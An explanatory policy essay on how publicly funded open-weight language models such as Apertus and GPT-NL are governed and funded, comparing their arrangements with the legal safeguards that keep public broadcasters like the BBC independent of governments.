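# Governing publicly funded open-weight AI: what public broadcasting can teach

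## What is a publicly funded open-weight model, and who runs the existing ones?

A publicly funded open-weight model is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that one or more governments pay for and that anyone may download, run and alter under a licence. Switzerland, Portugal, Singapore and the European Union all fund such models. Mostly universities and research institutes build them, with budgets far smaller than those of the large American and Chinese companies.

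Spending public money this way raises three questions. What values should the model follow when people ask it about politics, religion or ways to hurt someone, and who writes those values down? What safety tests should it pass before release, since nobody can recall it once others have copied it? And how does the builder stay independent of the government that funds it? Public broadcasters have faced versions of these problems for a century, so their arrangements are an obvious place to look for answers. But few authors have compared the two in detail, and most of the lessons for AI are inferences that nobody has yet proposed.

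A public broadcaster has a public duty, public funding and legal control over its own editorial decisions. The best-known example is the BBC. A royal charter establishes it and sets out its duties, a licence fee on households supplies most of its income, and ministers do not choose its programmes. A state broadcaster is also publicly funded, but the government directs its output. China Central Television, for example, answers to the Communist Party's publicity department. A broadcaster can be independent in law but not in practice. A government can turn a public broadcaster into a state one by filling its board with loyalists.

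### Weights and training

A language model is a long calculation. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into numbers and runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights are the numbers that the calculation applies to its input at each layer, and training sets them. The Swiss model Apertus comes in two main sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the larger one takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary external drive.

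Anyone who has that file and the much smaller program that runs it has the model. If training had taught the model to be polite about the prime minister, that habit would be spread across a great many numbers in the file rather than written as an instruction, and an inspector could not find it by reading them.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the builders start from random weights and feed the model enormous amounts of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The program minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1 per cent, so confident mistakes add the most. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025)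 report in *Apertus* that the model of that name was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 graphics processors.

Even this stage involves choices that a ministry might care about. The Apertus team used languages other than English for about 40 per cent of the pretraining data. It dropped documents whose owners had opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated collectors may take, and it applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to copies of the web from earlier years. It also changed the training objective, using a variant of the Goldfish method, which leaves some tokens out when calculating the model's prediction error so that the model never learns a whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this kept the model from reproducing texts word for word, even when they appeared 128 times in the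 training data.

Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may well respond with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The builders first train it on sample conversations with good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is preference alignment, in which the model produces several answers to a request, people or a rating system score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the answers that scored well. The Apertus team handled standard and controversial topics separately at this stage, and used a written set of principles, the Swiss AI Charter, for the controversial ones.

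Most of what a user would call the model's character or manners comes from post-training, which costs far less than pretraining. So anyone who downloads the weights can redo the post-training with different examples and get an assistant with different manners.

### Degrees of openness

The company behind a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and sells access to the model as a hosted service, which runs on the company's own computers and which the company can change, monitor or switch off. People can download and adapt the weights of an open-weight model, though the builder may keep the training data and code private. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and training record. Apertus is fully open, as is OLMo,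 from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Many builders call any downloadable model "open source", which irritates the Apertus team. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that open-weight developers often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

The difference matters a good deal for a publicly funded model. Outsiders can test how a model behaves using only its weights, but the data and training record also let them look for the cause. If a minister had pressed the builders to leave out a hostile newspaper's archive, tests of behaviour might never detect the omission, but a complete and honest data record would show it.

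Full openness has drawbacks. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, told Ibrahim that it puts some data out of reach, which hurts performance. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written partly by builders of the Singaporean and Swiss models, adds that publishing the pretraining data gives away any advantage a country had from its own texts, and that others can retrain an open model for malicious ends.

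The Swiss and the Dutch take different approaches to correcting a model that people have already downloaded. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* page offers the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use, but only to people who share an email address and accept a usage policy. The team updates its filters when someone asks it to delete personal data, and promises new weights at least twice a year. It "strongly" advises users to download the new weights every six months, but it can't force them to, because the old file keeps working.

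According to the *GPT‑NL* page of TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, GPT-NL's source code will be open, but its weights will be released under a controlled licence. This lets TNO know who uses the weights and tell those users about changes, for instance after a data owner withdraws. Whether GPT-NL still counts as open-weight depends on how freely TNO grants the licence. If TNO can refuse applicants for reasons of its own, GPT-NL is more like a product with registered customers than like Apertus.

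### The projects in late 2026

Lu and colleagues describe three legal routes for a government that wants a model built. A ministry or agency can build the model itself. A publicly funded research institute, non-profit or national laboratory can build it, with a public mandate and technical autonomy. Or the government can work through a company that it owns or has enough influence over. Nearly all the open projects take the second route.

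**Apertus** is the most fully documented of them. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 with 10 million hours of processor time on Alps, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's (CSCS) machine. They then founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run the initiative. According to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, the Board, which supervises the federal universities and research institutes, contributed 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, and the two universities and outside parties add more. Researchers from both universities sit in equal numbers on the institute's supervisory, management and research bodies. The executive directors of the two universities' AI centres run the institute together.

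EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* page mentions industry partnerships and donations, and the initiative's *Apertus* site names the telecoms company Swisscom as a strategic partner. The Swiss Confederation owns just over half of Swisscom, so some of this outside support comes from a company the state controls.

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, adding images, audio and a reasoning mode, and plans version 2.0 for 2027. Ibrahim reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September, with at least 70 outside deployments known to the team and more than a hundred derived models, though downloads are a poor measure of use. Reviews are mixed. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, while the Zurich agency Liip, which tested it in a search tool for citizens, has not yet used it in client projects. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino firm that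 works with the model and likes it, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Imanol Schlag, one of the three project leads, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announcement that competing with the frontier companies was never the aim.

**GPT-NL** is smaller and more cautious. TNO is building it from scratch with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which belongs to the justice ministry. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency pays 13.5 million euros on behalf of the economics ministry. The project's oddest feature is a Content Board that gives publishers and other data providers a voice in the model's future. They also get a share of the revenue. TNO does not specify what the board can decide or block, so it is unclear whether its members can veto decisions or only discuss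 them.

**OpenEuroLLM** spreads the work over about twenty universities, companies and computing centres in several European countries, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. It began in February 2025 with a three-year budget of 37.4 million euros, somewhat more than half from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The partners divide control among themselves, which brings its own difficulties. The EU is also backing a separate and much larger effort. In June 2026 a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop a high-grade open-source model, with a plan for one with more than 400 billion parameters (Monterie, 2026, *Ai-model met ruim 400 miljard parameters wint Europese ai-competitie*).

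The Portuguese government announced **Amália** in late 2024, gave the work to a group of universities and research centres, and set aside 5.5 million euros from the EU's pandemic recovery money. It launched in the summer of 2026 as the country's first open-source model for European Portuguese, according to *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026).

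AI Singapore, which the National University of Singapore hosts, builds **SEA-LION** by adapting other developers' pretrained models to Southeast Asian languages such as Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Filipino, which is cheaper than pretraining a new model. One version is based on Apertus. Teo told Ibrahim that AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because it is fully open, and researchers need to know exactly what went into a model. A country that adapts a foreign model inherits the choices its original developers made in pretraining, and it cannot find out what all those choices were if the developers published only the weights.

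The United States has no national model in the European sense. Its nearest equivalent is **OLMo**, developed by the Allen Institute for AI, a private non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for the institute's open models, roughly half of it public money.

In the table, "not stated" means that the project's own descriptions, as named above, leave the point out. A dash leaves the point open.

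| Project | Funder | Legal form | Who appoints the leadership | Length of funding | What is published | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Board, ETH Zurich, EPFL, outside partners; computing time from CSCS | Institute shared by two federal universities | Not stated | 2025–2028 (ETH Board grant) | Weights, data, code, intermediate versions, charter | Not stated |
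| GPT-NL | Dutch economics ministry, through the enterprise agency | Joint project of TNO, SURF and the Forensic Institute | Not stated | Not stated | Code, details of the dataset; weights under controlled licence | Not stated |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU and the partners | Consortium under an EU grant | – | Three years from February 2025 | Weights, data and code (promised) | – |
| Amália | Portuguese state, with EU recovery money | Group of universities and research centres | – | – | Open-source release | – |
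| SEA-LION | Government of Singapore | National programme inside a university | – | – | Weights | – |
| OLMo | US National Science Foundation, Nvidia, private donors | Private non-profit | The institute's own board | Five years from 2025 | Weights, data, code, training record | Allen Institute |

The fourth and last columns of the table, where someone from broadcasting would look first, contain very little. The ETH Board's announcement names the Swiss institute's two co-directors but not who can dismiss them. It describes three kinds of governing body but gives none of them the decision to release a model. These omissions are probably innocent, because the lead scientists in a university project decide when the work is ready and nobody thinks to write that down. But if a minister wanted a release delayed until after an election, or some of the model's answers softened first, the scientists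 would have no rule to cite in refusing.

The known funding periods in the funding column run from three to five years, so every one of these teams will need to ask for money again before long.

### Why governments build their own

Good models are easy to buy and, in open-weight form, free to download. The governments and their builders give several reasons for making more.

Almost everywhere, the first reason given for building these models is to reduce dependence on foreign companies. TNO wants full control over the model and its data, and wants to avoid relying on providers outside Europe. Lu and colleagues observe that leading providers are often foreign firms under foreign law, while officials increasingly treat the output of language models as trusted input to public decisions. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications,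 credits Switzerland with a meaningful step but stops short of calling it full sovereignty. That seems right, since the Swiss supercomputer Alps runs on processors from Nvidia, an American company.

Language is the reason with the strongest evidence. Commercial models often do worse in small languages because there is little text to learn from, and companies have no strong motive to improve performance in Romansh or Lao. Apertus's training data includes Romansh and Swiss German dialects. Portugal has a subtler complaint, which is that most of the Portuguese on the internet is Brazilian.

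Some projects aim to show that generative AI can be built within the law. Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, recounts in *GPT-NL* (2026) that GPT-NL grew out of a wish to find out whether anyone could build such AI while complying with privacy and copyright law. The Apertus team likewise filtered its training data to meet the data provisions of the EU's AI Act. If these models turn out to be useful, commercial developers will find it harder to argue that obeying the law is impossible.

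Training people is a less prominent motive, but possibly the one with the most certain benefit. The ETH Board cites estimates that only a few hundred people in the world can develop the largest models. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), notes that few students anywhere get to work on a modern model during their degree, but those at ETH Zurich and EPFL can.

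Officials also mention sensitive data, but protecting it doesn't require training a new model. Ticino's migration office wants to translate personal documents without sending them to a foreign company. It could do that with any capable open-weight model running on the canton's own computers, including one from Meta or Alibaba. Lu and colleagues argue more generally that a government that adapts an existing open model keeps full control of the adapted weights and their deployment, at far lower cost than training from scratch. But it gives up control over what went into the original model, including, in their account, the values and knowledge embedded in it. The strongest justification for funding pretraining is therefore that a country wants a say over those things, or wants its citizens to be able to check them. Both reasons make it more important who governs the builder.

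### Canada buys shares instead

Canada took the third route that Lu and colleagues describe on 29 October 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the federal government would invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz are also investing. The federal investment is dozens of times what the Dutch are spending on GPT-NL. It is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

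Canada's reasons overlap with the European ones, and Carney spoke of building and governing AI on Canada's own terms. But industrial policy matters more in Canada. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, described taking equity stakes as part of a strategy to stop promising companies from leaving the country.

The public gets a shareholding and a list of promises. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the promises: at least 1,000 new technical jobs and 1.7 billion dollars of additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, a Canadian headquarters and incorporation, research partnerships, and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress. A broadcaster's founding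 charter would include practical duties like these, but it would also state the service's purpose and who is responsible for its content.

The announced conditions do not require Cohere to publish any weights, training data or principles of behaviour. The safety conditions call for the company to keep working with an institute it already works with, but include no test that a model must pass before release. In November, investors were still asking what milestones Cohere had to meet and what powers the deal gave the government. Cohere wants to raise 7 billion Canadian dollars at a valuation of 35.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). If Ottawa pays its full amount on those terms, it will own an estimated 3.7 to 4.5 per cent of the company, depending on whether the valuation already counts the new money.

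A holding of that size would not normally let a government run a company, but it may carry special rights, and a state that is also a customer and a regulator can influence the company in other ways. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026), citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that the German government plans to take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro and is considering a larger one. One euro buys no meaningful share of the profits, so the government presumably wants whatever rights or standing come with the stake.

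Cohere's directors owe their duty to the company. If a minister asked them to change how a model answers questions about the government, they would treat the request as a business decision, and a business with a large public investor and many public customers has reasons to agree. Cohere does not have to publish the model's weights, so outsiders would have less to examine afterwards than they would with Apertus.

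## Is a language model enough like a broadcaster for the comparison to teach anything?

Before Ottawa bought into Cohere, several people had urged it to build a public model. One of them, Fenwick McKelvey, who studies digital policy at Concordia University in Montreal, suggested giving the job to the public broadcaster. He calls his idea CanGPT. In *Forget ChatGPT—Canada Can Cook Up Its Own AI*, an interview with The Walrus, he describes an open-source model that Canadians could use online or, ideally, on their own computers. He says earlier generations responded to radio and television by creating the BBC and the CBC, so perhaps the CBC could now train a model on its back catalogue. McKelvey (2025), in *Could a national, public ‘CanGPT’ be Canada’s answer to ChatGPT?*, again recommends Canada's public broadcasters as a guide.

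McKelvey thinks the archive would supply enough data, but that looks optimistic for a general model. A million hours of speech, at about 9,000 words an hour, is roughly 12 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Apertus was trained on. That might be enough for the small, specialised models he also has in mind. Schneier and Sanders (2026) don't involve the CBC in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, but they asked Canada in March, seven months before Ottawa chose Cohere, to fund a fully open public model and stop treating AI as a way to attract private capital.

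The most detailed proposal is in a 2024 essay published by Chatham House, a London policy institute. It calls for a British AI Corporation modelled on the BBC, with a charter that commits it to fairness, honesty and creativity. The government would put in about £250 million and give the corporation preferential access to public computers. After that, the corporation would earn most of its income from people using its products. The essay compares this to the BBC's start in 1922, when it took a cut from every radio set sold and so had a reason to make programmes that people wanted. But the BBC was then a private company owned by radio manufacturers and became a public corporation only in 1927, so its early finances are a better precedent for a start-up than for a public body.

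Others would give the work to the BBC itself. James Harding, who used to run BBC News, suggests a "BBC GPT" in *We Need To Establish The Independence Of The BBC* (2025), so that people could ask questions without telling American companies everything on their minds. Liverpool Hope University's *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General* (2026) describes a plan by David Reid, a professor there, for a British-hosted version of an existing open-weight model, along with lessons about AI. The BBC has considered training a model on its text archives, according to Reuters' *Britain’s BBC considers building in-house AI model*. But in July 2026 its director-general, Matt Brittin, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that no large language model was British (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

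This discussion belongs to a wider literature on "public AI", which *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. *Public AI*, a white paper by the Public AI Network (2024), a loose coalition of researchers and policy specialists, cites the BBC as an example of an organisation with a public mission that has kept innovating.

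The journalist Gideon Lichfield is less convinced. In the World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), he likens public AI to the BBC, but also to CERN, a post office, a power company and a library, and says there is no really good historical parallel. Governments have usually built infrastructure to fill gaps that companies left, whereas public AI would duplicate an existing industry, like building a second railway network alongside the first.

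### The argument behind the proposals

None of these authors sets out the argument step by step, but it goes roughly like this. A new technology is changing how people get information. Companies will supply too little of what the public needs from it. A government that controlled the technology directly could use it against its critics. So the public should pay for it through a body that the government does not direct.

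Most of these proposals draw on the BBC's mission and reputation but include much less about how it stays independent of ministers. Chatham House relies on start-up money and sales to make the new corporation independent, and doesn't explain who would appoint its board. Harding does discuss appointments and budgets, but only for the BBC.

The claim about information is the easiest to support. The British think tank IPPR studied which news outlets AI services used to answer questions about the news. Its report *Revealed* says that ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58 per cent of its answers, the Telegraph in 4 per cent and GB News in 3 per cent. ChatGPT used the BBC less than GB News, while Google's AI overviews used the BBC in 52.5 per cent of answers. British newspaper readers know roughly where the Guardian stands politically, but people who ask ChatGPT about the news may not realise how often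 its answers draw on the Guardian.

These figures are for hosted services, though, where a search tool fetches the articles and the company running the service decides which sources it can search. Someone who downloads Apertus gets the model without a search tool or a company to choose its sources.

### What the market leaves out

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and the supplier can't stop anyone from using it. An unscrambled radio broadcast is the textbook case. Another listener costs the station nothing, and the station can't make that listener pay, so companies either supply too little or rely on advertising.

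Published weights also fit the definition of a public good, since anyone can copy the file. Running the model does not, because every answer uses processor time that somebody has to pay for. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore class the leading models as impure public goods. They compare them to a free library so large that most visitors have to hire a private guide to find a book. On this account, publishing weights is economically closer to broadcasting than running a free chatbot is.

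But companies already give away a great deal of AI, including open weights. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can stop. Meta has reportedly decided that Llama 4 will be its last Llama release, and Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen coding tool in April 2026. This is a good reason to expect an unreliable supply, but it doesn't show that there is a shortage now.

Specific gaps in the market are easier to identify. Swedish researchers trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT handled Scandinavian languages badly, although commercial models have improved a good deal since. Few companies publish their training data. So the market argument supports spending on small languages and fully open models more clearly than spending on a national rival to ChatGPT.

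Public broadcasters also matter because people tune in, but few people use public models. Tan and colleagues report that in January 2026 one of Meta's smaller Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 170,000 for an OLMo model of similar size. Quality is part of the reason. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) give the first Apertus a score of 69.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5, which better models have since replaced, scored above 92.

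Vincent and colleagues warned in 2023 that public AI must be competitive or risk irrelevance, though they thought even an unpopular model could train officials, help scientists and set standards. Lichfield hopes for an indirect effect. He compares public AI to an imaginary state supermarket chain that sells only healthy food at cost and grows big enough to change what private supermarkets stock. This effect also depends on size, and he admits the idea sounds crazy.

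A government could also regulate the companies that build models instead of building its own. Tan and colleagues answer that regulation can curb harm but does little to guarantee that anyone gets a usable model. Lichfield adds that regulators can tell when a water company has failed, because the water is dirty, whereas AI can go wrong in too many ways to list. He is right, but if nobody can specify what failure looks like, it will also be hard to tell whether a public model is doing its job.

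### Radio frequencies were scarce

Two radio stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. Governments therefore had to decide who could broadcast, and it seemed reasonable to ask whoever got a frequency to serve everyone. Nothing comparable limits the number of language models.

In Germany, Feld, Fuest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Für eine grundlegende Reform des öffentlich-rechtlichen Rundfunks* that new technology and the abundance of channels, streaming services and social media have weakened the case for public broadcasting. If they are right, anyone who copies public broadcasting for AI is copying an institution that is becoming harder to justify.

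But scarcity was never the only justification. In 1986 the German Federal Constitutional Court held that, where private stations compete with public ones, the law must guarantee the population a basic service with full information and a range of opinion. Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, traces this to the public broadcasters' freedom from ratings and advertising income. That reason doesn't depend on the number of channels. It would also apply to a model whose builder doesn't need to sell subscriptions or keep people chatting, though the court ruled on broadcasting and the extension to AI is an inference.

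The Public AI Network sees the cost of computing, data and specialists as a new kind of scarcity that keeps development in the hands of a few firms. This is a shortage of money and chips, and a government can ease it without an institution like the BBC, by sharing a supercomputer or enforcing competition law.

Broadcast frequencies were scarce, which gave governments a reason to impose fairness rules on private stations as well as public ones. Language models don't need scarce frequencies, so governments have a weaker case for telling private AI companies to be impartial, but they can still ask for impartiality in a model they pay for.

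### A programme is finished and a model is not

A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, which its editors can approve beforehand. A language model generates a new answer each time, so nobody can approve its answers in advance. Users of open weights, such as Ticino with its translations or AI Singapore with its adapted model, also have little in common with an audience watching the evening news.

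The Public AI Network separates building blocks, such as datasets and models, from complete services that people use directly. The BBC is its example of a complete service, whereas it lists SEA-LION and GPT-SW3 as building blocks. In 2024 it found no complete public AI service to list. Its closest comparison with the BBC therefore did not cover the open-weight models that governments were funding.

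The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit project, now offers something closer to a complete service. It lets people use Apertus online for free, with computing power donated by governments and companies. Chatham House assumes such a hosted service when it suggests that the corporation it proposes could switch off a function that made society less fair, because the corporation could not do this to downloaded copies.

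Developers of open-weight models still make editorial choices, but they make them earlier, during post-training, much as an editor writes guidelines for reporters who will cover stories that haven't happened yet. Many people who build on a model will keep those choices because changing them takes work.

A news agency such as Agence France-Presse may be a closer match for an open-weight model than a television channel is. Newspapers buy the agency's reports, then cut them, rewrite them and mix them with their own. The agency is responsible for what it supplied, and the newspaper for what it printed. None of the works cited above makes this comparison, but it suits downloadable weights, while the comparison with a broadcaster suits a hosted service.

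### Governments want to use the models themselves

Ministries want AI to help process their paperwork, a use they don't have for BBC programmes. The Logic reports that Canada's budget of November 2025 promised a Canadian-made AI tool for the whole federal government. The government's technology agency will lead the work, with help from the defence department and the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence. Public servants already have a chatbot called CANChat that runs on the government's own language models, according to the Government of Canada's *GC AI* page. In these cases the government is a customer entitled to tell its supplier what it wants, which it shouldn't do with a newsroom.

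Sanders and Schneier find this tension in Apertus. Public employees build it and the Swiss administration is supposed to use it, but the scientists keep it apart from political institutions because they don't want politicians making decisions about it. Sanders and Schneier think citizens may expect to oversee it as they do a public water or electricity company. Someone from broadcasting might see the same separation as the model's main protection.

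It would be ordinary accountability for politicians to oversee spending, security and reliability, but interference for them to oversee how the model describes the governing party. A founding charter could let parliament inspect the accounts and still forbid ministers to influence the model's answers.

Open weights make it easier than in broadcasting to serve government without changing what the public gets, because a ministry can download the model and retrain its own copy. Some pressure would remain, since a builder whose biggest users are government departments may spend the next year improving document translation instead of anything the public asked for.

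Tan and colleagues also respond to the objection that public AI would be inefficient and easy for outside interests to capture. They cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as evidence that public bodies can resist capture. GPS is an odd example because the American military built it and runs it, so it shows that governments can produce excellent technology but not that they will refrain from controlling it. Ministers also have little reason to interfere with physicists' findings about particles. They care a great deal about what broadcasters tell voters, so broadcasting is a more demanding test of whether public money can come without political control.

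### Libraries, utilities, laboratories and central banks

Of the other patterns, the **library** best explains free access. A librarian lends a book without asking what the reader will do with it, much as a builder publishes weights. The Public AI Inference Utility describes itself as public libraries for AI. But a library holds books that other people wrote, so it doesn't have to defend their contents as its own. A model's builders trained it to answer in a particular way, so they can't disown its answers as easily.

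The **public utility** comparison suits a hosted service that schools and hospitals rely on. It accounts for duties to serve everyone, keep prices low and avoid breakdowns. Lichfield adds that a government can require a utility to do good as well as avoid harm, such as by making a water company pay for the sewers. But people don't agree on what makes a good answer about immigration in the way that engineers can agree on what clean water is.

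Most of the existing projects resemble a research laboratory. CERN shows why countries might pool money for equipment that none could afford alone, and why scientists expect to run their own project. Times Higher Education reported in 2023 that Tony Blair and William Hague wanted a new national AI laboratory to reduce Britain's reliance on Google DeepMind.

But laboratories reward scientists for discoveries, not for the maintenance that a public service needs. Imanol Schlag of the Apertus team told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for civic use involves many tasks that earn a scientist no publications or credit towards tenure. A separate Swiss cooperative now exists to work with the Swiss AI Initiative, which may help.

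The central bank is the best example to follow for independence with a narrow task. Harding wants the government to free the BBC as it freed the Bank of England in 1997, when ministers kept the power to set the inflation target but gave up setting interest rates. He doesn't apply this to AI, but parliament could likewise write down what a public model is for and leave the training to its builders. Anyone can compare the inflation rate with the target, but fairness between political views has no agreed measure, so the builders would need some other way to prove that they had done what parliament asked.

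## What legal arrangements keep a public broadcaster independent of the government that funds it?

A parliament can order a broadcaster to be fair, but ministers who dislike the results may still be able to replace its leaders or rewrite its founding terms. Much of the law that protects broadcasters therefore covers who can amend the founding document, who appoints and dismisses the board, and who may give it orders. The AI version of each rule is an inference from broadcasting.

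### The founding document

Ministers write the BBC's royal charter, and the monarch grants it on their advice. Parliament debates the draft, but ministers do not need its approval. Article 3 of the UK government's *BBC Charter* requires the corporation to be "independent in all matters concerning the fulfilment of its Mission", particularly in editorial and creative decisions. The same article makes that independence subject to the rest of the charter, other laws and the Framework Agreement, a contract between the BBC and the culture secretary that sets out the details. In that agreement, the BBC accepts obligations that "restrict, to some extent, its future freedom of action".

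The charter expires on 31 December 2027. If nothing replaced it, the BBC would cease to exist, according to the UK government's *Britain's Story* (2025), the green paper (consultation document) that opened the current review. This deadline gives ministers a lot of bargaining power. While a charter is in force, they need the BBC's agreement for some changes, such as altering the number of board members, but as it nears expiry they can offer new terms knowing that the BBC would have to close without a new charter.

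The government now intends to end the ten-year renewals of the BBC's charter. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, announced a permanent charter on 17 March 2026 (Eastern Eye, *Lisa Nandy ends BBC's fight for survival with permanent royal charter*). She said that the terms, structures and funding were still under negotiation (PoliticsHome, *Public Backs Long-Term Protection For BBC, Poll Suggests*, 2026). The BBC had asked for an end to the renewals, according to the trade publication IBC. MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee also recommended a permanent charter in a report of 1 October (summarised in Cooper-Fiske, *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*, 2026). They would keep a formal public consultation every ten years, the part of the present system that ministers defend most often.

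None of this is law yet. The government promised to publish a white paper setting out its decisions before the end of 2026. It had received more than 110,000 responses from the public, according to the British Broadcasting Challenge, a campaign group (*BBC Charter Review*). CAMRI, a media research institute at the University of Westminster, expected firmer proposals in the autumn and a signed charter early in 2027 (*Matt Brittin*). The House of Lords was still waiting for the white paper on 18 September, when it published the Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026). The white paper had still not appeared at the start of December, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had just told MPs that the government had made no decision on the licence fee (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*).

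*A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026), from the campaign group the Media Reform Coalition, argues that a permanent charter will not keep politicians out unless the government also gives up its powers over the charter, appointments and funding. The coalition has a point about the charter at least, because a permanent document protects the BBC only as well as its amendment rule does. *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026), from the London think tank Demos, proposes a "public lock", under which any amendment that threatened the BBC's future would need supermajorities in all four UK legislatures and deliberation by a citizens' assembly. That would let any one legislature block a change that most voters wanted. The lock would also be vulnerable, since an ordinary Act of Parliament could repeal it.

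If the BBC were set up by an Act of Parliament, ministers would have to win votes in Parliament to change it. Channel 4, another British public broadcaster, was set up this way, as was the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). How much protection this gives depends on the parliament. A British government with a large majority can usually pass what it likes, but an Australian government rarely controls the Senate, so it has to persuade other parties before it can amend the ABC's Act. British ministers see no benefit in a statute for the BBC and argue in the green paper that a charter strikes the right balance between independence and accountability. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson* treats either a permanent charter or a statute as acceptable.

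A constitution is the hardest of these documents to change. Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law guarantees "freedom of reporting by means of broadcasts", and amending it takes a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The Federal Constitutional Court reads the article as forbidding the state to control a broadcaster. In 1961 the court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government from launching a television company owned by the federal state. The BBC lacks this protection, because British courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament that put it under a minister.

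Public AI projects mostly have weaker foundations than any of these. OpenEuroLLM's three-year grant runs out in early 2028, so it faces the same kind of deadline as the BBC, but sooner after its launch. The university projects may have one protection that the BBC lacks. Apertus falls outside the article of Switzerland's constitution that guarantees the independence of radio and television, but a separate article guarantees the freedom of research and teaching, which plausibly covers its scientists' choice of data and methods. However, academic freedom also protects a professor who stops maintaining the model, so it suits a public service less well.

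A statute could make an AI body permanent and require a public review of its tasks every five years or so, since AI changes much faster than television. The review could change those tasks but not close the body. Where the constitution allows, the statute could also require a two-thirds vote to amend its clauses on independence.

### Who appoints the board and who can dismiss it

The BBC's board has 14 members. The government runs the appointment of five of them: the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board chooses five more non-executives, and the director-general and three other executives fill the remaining seats. The charter requires the chair to be chosen through a "fair and open competition" that follows the government's code on public appointments.

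This stops a minister from giving the job to a friend without advertising it, but the minister can still choose the friend after a properly run competition. The Media Reform Coalition's *BBC governance needs urgent and radical reform* objects in particular to Boris Johnson's appointment of Robbie Gibb, a former adviser to Theresa May, to the board.

The MPs' report of 1 October called for an end to all political appointments. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), the public wants a BBC that is independent of the government, and the next charter should strengthen that independence both in fact and perception. Demos notes that the committee also asked the government to consider how board members could be removed. The green paper had already raised the possibility of changing the government's role, without committing ministers to anything.

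Demos proposes an independent commission to appoint the board, and Johnson an independent panel, but somebody still has to choose the commission or panel. If the board picked all its own successors, ministers would have no say, but the board might end up with only members who agree with one another, and the public would have no way to remove them.

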